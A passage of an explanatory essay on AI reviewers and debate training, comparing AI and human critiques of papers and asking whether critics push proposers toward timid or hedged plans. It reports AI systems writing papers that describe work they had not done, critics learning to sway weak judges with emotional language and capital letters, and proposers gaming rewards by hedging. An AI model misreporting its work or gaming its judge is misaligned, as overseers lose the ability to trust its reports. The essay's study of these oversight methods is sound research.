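These results show that the AI reviews made a better impression, including on experienced editors, but not that their objections were true or material. Suppose one review raises eight detailed objections, three of them false, and another raises three, all true. A reader who doesn't check them against the paper may well find the longer review more thorough. GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict is particularly weak evidence, because model judges are known to favour certain kinds of formatting regardless of content.

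King thinks the AI reviews are better partly because human reviewers try not to offend anyone. King may be right about the comments, but the models in Ho and colleagues' test approved most of the unsound proposals. Writing blunt criticism and giving a strict verdict are separate skills, and a model could have only one of them.

King and Worthington suggest that an author could send a journal the paper, an AI review and a reply to that review, and that the editor could then decide whether to ask for a human review as well. This closely resembles a debate with a proposer, a critic and a judge. The proposal's main advantage over trusting the preferred review is that the author can answer false objections before the editor decides.

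### Checking objections one at a time

Criticism can be persuasive without being correct, as OpenAI found in 2024 when it trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, human raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. It also caught more bugs than the human reviewers did, but it invented some as well. Settings that made it catch more real bugs also made it invent more bugs and raise more nitpicks. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

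In research, someone has to compare each objection with the paper. For *ReviewScore*, 15 graduate students spent 244 hours checking 657 weaknesses and questions from reviews of 40 ICLR submissions. The researchers found that people often disagreed about whether a criticism was correct because the criticism mixed true and false premises or relied on an unstated one. They therefore had a model list every premise of a criticism, and used a logic program to check that the conclusion followed from those premises. The students then judged each premise separately.

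The same method helps with the style objection to the sycophancy plan, which assumes that the treated copy uses more formatting than the untreated one. If both format their answers alike, the grader's bias should affect both about equally and wouldn't explain a difference between them. A proposer could check the assumption by comparing the two copies' formatting, without regrading anything.

Models were only moderately good at spotting false criticisms. The eight models in *ReviewScore* agreed with the students with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more closely on individual premises than on whole criticisms. A judge in a debate would probably also benefit from splitting objections into premises, but it would still miss many false objections.

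In the largest study of individual objections, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 physics, biology and health papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest. A criticism passed if it was correct, addressed something significant and included enough evidence.

Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% passed, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

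The format may explain part of this result. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms and told them to support each one with quotations. The human reviewers had no such limit and made 8.8 criticisms each on average. Some of these were hardly objections, such as one reviewer's question about whether the authors would recommend combining their method with several others. The human reviewers might also have scored higher if they had been told to submit only their five best-supported criticisms. That would support limiting the number of objections in a debate.

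Even so, 40% of the best AI reviewer's criticisms failed at least one test. A review with four criticisms, each with an independent 40% chance of failing, has about an 87% chance of containing at least one that fails. A judge who accepts or rejects a review as a whole will usually get something wrong.

### A well-supported objection that may not matter

One criticism in Kim and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to judge significance. The paper under review presented a faster way to simulate the motion of molecules, which involved solving a matrix equation many times. The AI reviewer objected that the calculation could fail if the matrix became nearly singular, that is, if some of its rows were almost combinations of others. It quoted the paper, the source code and the software library's manual. It also reported that it had run the calculation on a singular matrix and that the code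 had crashed.

The reviewer named a specific fault and tested it, which is much better evidence than a generic complaint that the method may be unstable. But the test shows only that the code fails on a nearly singular matrix, not that any of the paper's simulations came close to producing one. The reviewer called the problem "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail". Whether that is right depends on how often the matrix becomes nearly singular in practice. The authors could find out by checking their own runs. Until they do, the objection casts more doubt on the claim that the method is robust than on the published results.

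### Where reviewers go wrong

Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in AI reviews but not in human ones. Three of them caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers didn't know the methodological conventions of narrow fields, lost track of material in long papers and their supplements, and exaggerated minor problems.

Specialists often leave unstated the assumptions that everyone in their field shares, and a reviewer who doesn't know the field's conventions can mistake the omission for a flaw. The proposer can answer by naming the convention, but the judge then needs to know enough about the field to recognise it. Conventions can also be wrong, and an outsider may be the only person who questions them. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, so the AI reviewers do raise points that people miss.

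Using several AI reviewers adds less than one might hope. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so a judge shouldn't treat the same objection from several models as independent evidence.

According to *CoCoReviewBench*, authors most often dispute what human reviewers say about experiments, methods and comparisons with earlier work. Reviewers contradict one another most about the originality of the method, the clarity of the writing and the quality of the experiments. Authors have an interest in disputing criticism, so a dispute doesn't prove the reviewer wrong. But readers can check many technical objections against the paper, so a rebuttal is more useful for these than for objections about originality.

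A judge can infer very little about a paper's quality from the number of objections it receives. In a sample of 804 conference reviews, *PRAIB* (2026) found an average of 5.93 weaknesses in reviews of rejected papers and 5.24 in reviews of accepted ones. That difference is small compared with the variation between individual reviews, which listed anywhere from none to 40. Good papers evidently attract many objections too, and counting them would mostly measure how much each reviewer tends to write.

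### AI reviewing at conferences

Conferences and journals are already using AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues note that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, produced AI reviews for all 22,977 submissions to its main track, and that the medical journal *NEJM AI* has tried them in a fast-track process. AAAI-26 shows that AI review is practical at this scale, but someone still has to check a sample of the objections to find out how many are true.

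In the review cycle before its 2025 conference, ICLR used AI to criticise reviews instead of papers. According to an account published by the Lifeboat Foundation, researchers randomly chose about 20,000 reviews to receive private AI feedback shortly after they were written, and another 20,000 to receive none. The feedback made reviews clearer and more helpful to authors. Because the assignment was random, the researchers can attribute the improvement to the AI. However, a clear review can still contain false objections.

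Conference decisions are a poor standard for testing AI reviewers, because human committees often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. Kim and colleagues report that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been three-quarters. The committees did better than chance, but an AI reviewer that perfectly imitated one would still often contradict the other.

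### Using AI reviewers in debate training

AI reviewers currently seem more useful as critics than as judges. A critic can be useful even if many of its objections fail, as long as somebody checks them, whereas a judge's errors directly affect the reward. The reviewers in these studies also had no incentive to win, so a developer couldn't assume that the 60% pass rate would hold after debate training.

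A judge's criticism also depends on what the judge can inspect. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and used GPT-6 Astra to judge the 135 resulting papers. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because the system described work it had not done. Some papers also contained figures that contradicted the system's own logs. A judge who sees only the finished paper has little chance of noticing such problems. Human scientists always agreed with the AI judge's conclusions about the direction of the research, but they agreed with its assessment of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

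Developers can measure some of a judge's errors without knowing which proposals are good. They can plant a flaw in a plan and see whether the verdict changes, which Ho and colleagues did as one check on their results. For the sycophancy plan, a developer could delete the untreated copy and ask the judge about both versions. The developer could also keep the original plan and add a critic's false claim that it has no control group. A good judge would reject the damaged plan and ignore the false claim. Repeating this with many plans would show how often the judge misses planted flaws and how often it accepts false objections. Doing so throughout training would show whether the critic was learning to fool the judge. The method covers only flaws that somebody thinks of planting, so it can't measure how often a judge misses a false assumption that the whole field shares.

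## Whether objections push authors toward timid or hedged work

The objection about much larger models didn't defeat the plan for making language models less sycophantic, because the plan contained no claims about such models. A proposer could take this lesson too far. If every claim gives a critic something to attack, the safest plan contains almost no claims, and a model in training might gradually learn to write plans that are easy to defend but hardly worth carrying out. Whether this happens depends on whether objections count against ambitious work more than unambitious work.

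### Three drafts of one plan

Suppose a model writes three versions of the sycophancy plan. The bold draft applies the method to models of several sizes and predicts how the effect will change with size. The modest draft is the original plan for one mid-sized model. The hedged draft proposes to explore whether fine-tuning may influence sycophancy in some settings, and it makes no prediction.

Without a critic, the judge would give the bold draft a reward of 1.0, the modest draft 0.6 and the hedged draft 0.4. We assume for now that these rewards are fair and already account for the chance that something goes wrong. A critic could attack six assumptions in the bold draft, two in the modest draft and none in the hedged draft. All these numbers are invented to illustrate how different kinds of criticism would change the rewards.

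| Draft | Exposed assumptions | No critic | Critic costs every draft 0.3 | Critic costs 0.12 per exposed assumption | Critic always wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Modest | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Hedged | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |

A critic that subtracts 0.3 from every draft's reward does no harm here. Many training methods compare the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. The flat penalty lowers that average from about 0.67 to about 0.37, but the bold draft is still 0.33 above it, so the model learns the same thing. This may partly explain why proposers kept getting more accurate in the Qwen experiment while their critics condemned every solution.

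If the critic deducts 0.12 for each exposed assumption, the order reverses. The hedged draft now gets the highest reward and the bold draft the lowest, so training makes hedged drafts more likely. If the critic always wins outright, all three drafts get zero reward, and training favors none of them.

In this example, each exposed assumption adds 0.1 to a draft's value, so exposing one is worthwhile only if the draft loses less than 0.1 in verdicts as a result. Criticism therefore distorts the work only if objections hurt ambitious drafts more than others, and by more than the ambition adds.

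Limiting the number of objections would help. If the critic could raise only one, the rewards would be 0.88, 0.48 and 0.40, and the bold draft would again have the highest. However, a critic with six targets can choose the most damaging one, so a single objection might lower the bold draft's reward by much more than 0.12.

Mathematics problems are a poor test of whether objections push authors toward timid or hedged work, because a contest problem has one answer and a proposer can't make its solution safer by claiming less. Grant applicants can make their proposals safer this way, and researchers have studied how reviewers treat bolder proposals.

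### Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 proposals about endocrine disease, of roughly six pages each. The organisers gave each of 142 medical researchers 15 randomly chosen proposals, making 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

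A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the expected score by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64), or about one standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate uses only the 689 evaluator-proposal pairs for proposals from inside the university, because the researchers lacked publication records and other background data for the other applicants.

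Among the less novel proposals, reviewers' scores rose with novelty. The penalty for novelty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal by about seven places in a ranking of 150. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of that drop.

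The low scores may have been right, since Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals are worth less on average. They cite Lee Fleming's research on patents, which found that novel combinations of technologies do worse on average, but their results vary more and lead to breakthroughs. A funder that wants breakthroughs might sensibly support work with a low average score. Novelty is also only a rough measure of ambition, since a small, safe study can combine two keywords that nobody has combined before.

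In the same experiment, reviewers whose own publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more problems, but they inferred this from the scores and did not analyse any written objections. The expert penalty was not significantly larger for novel proposals, so in terms of the three drafts, it looked more like the flat penalty than the penalty on boldness. This is weak evidence, because a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

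Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies also disadvantage novel ideas by taking a simple average of reviewers' scores, because such ideas seldom get high marks from every reviewer. Debate training often averages several verdicts too, so it could have the same problem. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers did not disagree more about novel proposals than about others, which suggests that they mostly agreed in marking them down.

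These results concern reviewers, and authors may or may not become timid in response. *The Novelty Paradox* cites an older finding that 33% to 48% of natural scientists whose ideas were initially rejected by funders stopped working on them. That is a large effect on what gets studied, but it doesn't show whether those scientists moved on to something safer, and some of the ideas presumably deserved to be dropped.

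### How one low score leads to another

A critic in a debate tries to lower the judge's opinion of a proposal after the judge has read it. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar situation in two medical research competitions, with 369 reviewers, 97 proposals and 761 reviews. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other experts. The reviewers could then change their own scores, which went up to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other.

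Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, both compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism has more influence than praise.

Part of the gap arose because reviewers who gave the top score could never see a higher one, and high scores had more room to fall. Reviewers with middling scores could see scores in either direction. They lowered their own by 0.63 after seeing a lower score and raised them by 0.56 after seeing a higher one, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was wider when the researchers compared decisions by the same reviewer, but those estimates were less precise. Criticism clearly influenced the reviewers, but the evidence that it influenced them more than praise did is fairly weak.

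In 160 of the reviews, the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. In those reviews, 40 scores went down, 14 went up and 106 stayed the same. Six of the 15 proposals that would have won on the original scores lost their places. So even modest changes in scores can decide which work goes ahead.

Reviewers who saw low scores often went looking for faults. One had given a proposal 5 and then saw scores of 1 to 3. The reviewer lowered the mark to 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a factor that could alter the gut bacteria they wanted to study. That may well be a material objection, and perhaps the low scores made a hasty reviewer more careful. But a reviewer who believes a proposal is weak can always find a reason, and this one was reacting to scores the researchers had made up. Lane and colleagues did not report whether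 the new objections were correct.

They also did not measure how risky the proposals were, so the experiment can't show that criticism hurt the ambitious ones most. Their argument that criticism favours conservative work depends on the assumption that riskier proposals have more weaknesses for a reviewer to find, as does the example with the three drafts. The assumption is plausible, but neither the example nor the experiment provides evidence for it.

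### Do harsh critics seem more intelligent?

An objection can count against a proposal more than it should if the judge mistakes harshness for expertise. In two studies reported in *Brilliant but Cruel*, Amabile (1983) showed people excerpts from positive and negative book reviews, including versions she had edited to change the balance of the review but not its content. Readers liked the negative reviewers less but thought them more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review more highly.

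*A Sad Fact of Life*, a 2014 magazine column, describes two experiments on negative reviews. Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two *New York Times* reviews by the same critic, and she recalls that they found the negative version smarter "by a lot". Bryan Gibson later had 117 students watch a short film and review it for a partner. Those trying to seem intelligent reviewed it more negatively than those trying to seem warm. Gibson told the columnist that other researchers had hardly followed up his study.

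The more recent *Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) found instead that people generally consider negative reviewers less credible. It reports twelve studies with reviews of products and places such as blenders, wine and hiking trails. The difference was about 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.27 to 0.54) in a pooled analysis that included a study with no significant effect. The measures of credibility covered expertise as well as trustworthiness, so the result conflicts quite directly with Amabile's.

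Kim and Goodman attribute the penalty to readers' distrust of anyone who breaks the pattern of mostly positive online reviews. The penalty disappeared when people expected complaints, as with reviews of a driver's licence office, or had no expectations because the brand was new. A debate judge knows the critic's job is to object, so negativity alone would probably not make the critic less credible. It might not make the critic look clever either, since every critic would be equally negative.

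All these experiments used people as judges, and most of the reviews were about ordinary purchases. The best evidence on model judges comes from debate training, where critics facing weak judges learned to use emotional language and capital letters. A judge swayed by these tactics marks a draft down too much for every objection, which would most hurt bold drafts with many assumptions open to attack.

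In a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020), a collection of essays in Amabile's honour, Justin Berg proposes that optimistic, benevolent judges may evaluate creative ideas more accurately than critical ones. His evidence is preliminary, but if he is right, people who criticise ideas to look intelligent may judge them less accurately as a result.

### When criticism improves the work

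Authors can respond to an objection by fixing the problem. A proposer who adds two more training runs after the single-run objection improves the plan without giving anything up. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, training against a critic made biographies much more accurate, and most of the gain did not come from writing less.

Experiments with people suggest that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between critic and author. MIT Sloan's *Should We Allow Criticism While Brainstorming* describes an experiment in which pairs of people looked for solutions to a dispute between a union and management. Criticism made their ideas more creative when both people represented the union, and less creative when they represented opposite sides. Debate training resembles the second arrangement, since one side's gain is usually the other's loss.

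The critic's status can matter too. HCAMag's *How Negative Feedback Stifles Creativity* describes a study led by Yeun Joon Kim at the Rotman School of Management. The study found that negative feedback from supervisors or peers reduced the creativity of people's later work, while criticism from junior staff tended to increase it. A model in training has no boss, so this finding probably has little relevance to debate training. The result about competition may not apply either, if it depends on people becoming defensive.

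A critic can also push a proposer toward bolder work by objecting to timidity. The hedged draft exposes no assumptions, but it also predicts nothing, and a critic could object to that. If the objection lowered the draft's reward by 0.3, from 0.40 to 0.10, the modest draft would win with 0.36, and the bold draft would still get only 0.28. Treating emptiness as a material flaw would therefore move the proposer only from the hedged draft to the modest one. For the bold draft to win, the judge would also have to stop penalizing exposed assumptions too heavily.

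This requires a judge who cares whether a plan is worth carrying out. The models Baig and colleagues tested seem badly suited to this, because they could recognise novelty fairly well but gave it little weight. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviewing could make research more uniform, Inside Higher Ed reports.

### What models do when every claim is a risk

No published study has measured whether debate training makes proposers more timid. The mathematics experiments recorded whether answers were correct, and Guan and Hou's proposers barely changed. The nearest evidence comes from training models to write accurate answers to open questions, where, as in a debate, each extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

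*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compares several rewards by how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. A model that had learned nothing should win about 50% of these comparisons.

| What the reward covers | Win rate against the original model |
| --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, detail and relevance | 45.7% |

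Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers worse overall, although more of their statements were true. Adding a reward for detail, meant to make the answers more informative, raised the measured detail partly because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance alongside accuracy worked best. It raised the share of correct statements by 23.1 percentage points and the level of detail by 23%, so answers can become more accurate without losing content.

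A timid answer can therefore be long. A research proposer could also write a long, timid plan by filling it with undisputed background and leaving out any prediction that might fail. Counting the plan's words, or even its true statements, would not reveal that it is timid.

Other researchers have tried to prevent the problem. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines rewards for factual accuracy and general answer quality with a penalty for excessive length. The penalty discourages padding, but it could also discourage useful detail if it is too strong.

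The clearest loss of content was in Wu and colleagues' test with a critic that did not learn, where the biographies contained fewer correct facts. If a research critic is predictable, a proposer might drop every claim of the kind the critic usually questions, doubtful or not.

How judges treat admissions of uncertainty also matters a lot, but there seems to be no good evidence on this. A proposer learns to overclaim if the judge treats "we are not sure this will work" as a weakness, and to put "may" everywhere if the judge stops criticising any claim that contains the word. Researchers could test a judge by giving it versions of the same plan that differ only in stated confidence, and checking whether it prefers the one whose confidence fits the evidence.

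### Telling caution from hedging

Weaker claims are sometimes justified. The three-draft example assumed that the bold draft was really worth 1.0. Suppose instead that the judge had overlooked a real risk in each exposed assumption, and that each risk lowers a draft's value by 0.12. The drafts are then really worth 0.28, 0.36 and 0.40. The rewards are the same as before, but the critic has corrected the judge, and the proposer is right to choose the hedged draft. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from the rewards alone.

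Whether a qualification is justified or just hedging depends on the evidence. If one training run reduces sycophancy by five points, the proposer should write that the method "may" help, because luck could explain the difference. The same wording is hedging if ten runs each reduce it by about twenty points.

Researchers can partly distinguish warranted caution from hedging by measuring calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose a proposer gives each of 100 separate predictions a 70% chance of being true. If about 70 come true, its caution was warranted. If 90 do, it was hedging, and if only 50 do, it was overclaiming.

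Calibration alone is easy to exploit. A proposer could say it is 99% sure that fine-tuning will change at least one of the model's answers, and be right nearly every time. So researchers also need to measure how much the proposer claims, for example by how many outcomes a prediction rules out. "Sycophancy will fall by 10 to 20 points" and "Sycophancy will fall by 0 to 60 points" could both come from well-calibrated proposers, but the narrower prediction is far more useful.

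Another way is to make every proposer answer the same list of questions, so that it can't choose the easy ones. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, a proposer who says 90% scores 0.09 on average, and one who hedges by saying 60% scores 0.18. The questions could come from finished but unpublished experiments, which would avoid a long wait for results.

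Comparing the same proposer before and after debate training would then help to separate the possible effects:

| Change in calibration | Change in the amount claimed | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence disappears | Falls somewhat | Warranted caution |
| Predictions start to come true more often than stated | Stays the same or falls | Hedging |
| Good before and after | Falls sharply | Retreat to safe claims |
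| Good before and after | Rises | Better work |

The comparison needs a control, since any training might change how a model writes. The natural control is a copy of the proposer trained on the same tasks with the same judge but no critic. If both models became equally vague, the judge would be a more likely cause than the objections.

These measures would still miss a proposer that makes precise, well-calibrated predictions about experiments nobody needs. To detect that, researchers would have to look at which projects the proposer chooses. They could use the keyword method from the grant study to see whether its plans become more conventional. They could also ask experts how much they would learn if each plan succeeded, without telling them which copy wrote it. Experts disagree widely about such questions, so detecting a small drop in ambition would take many plans and many readers.
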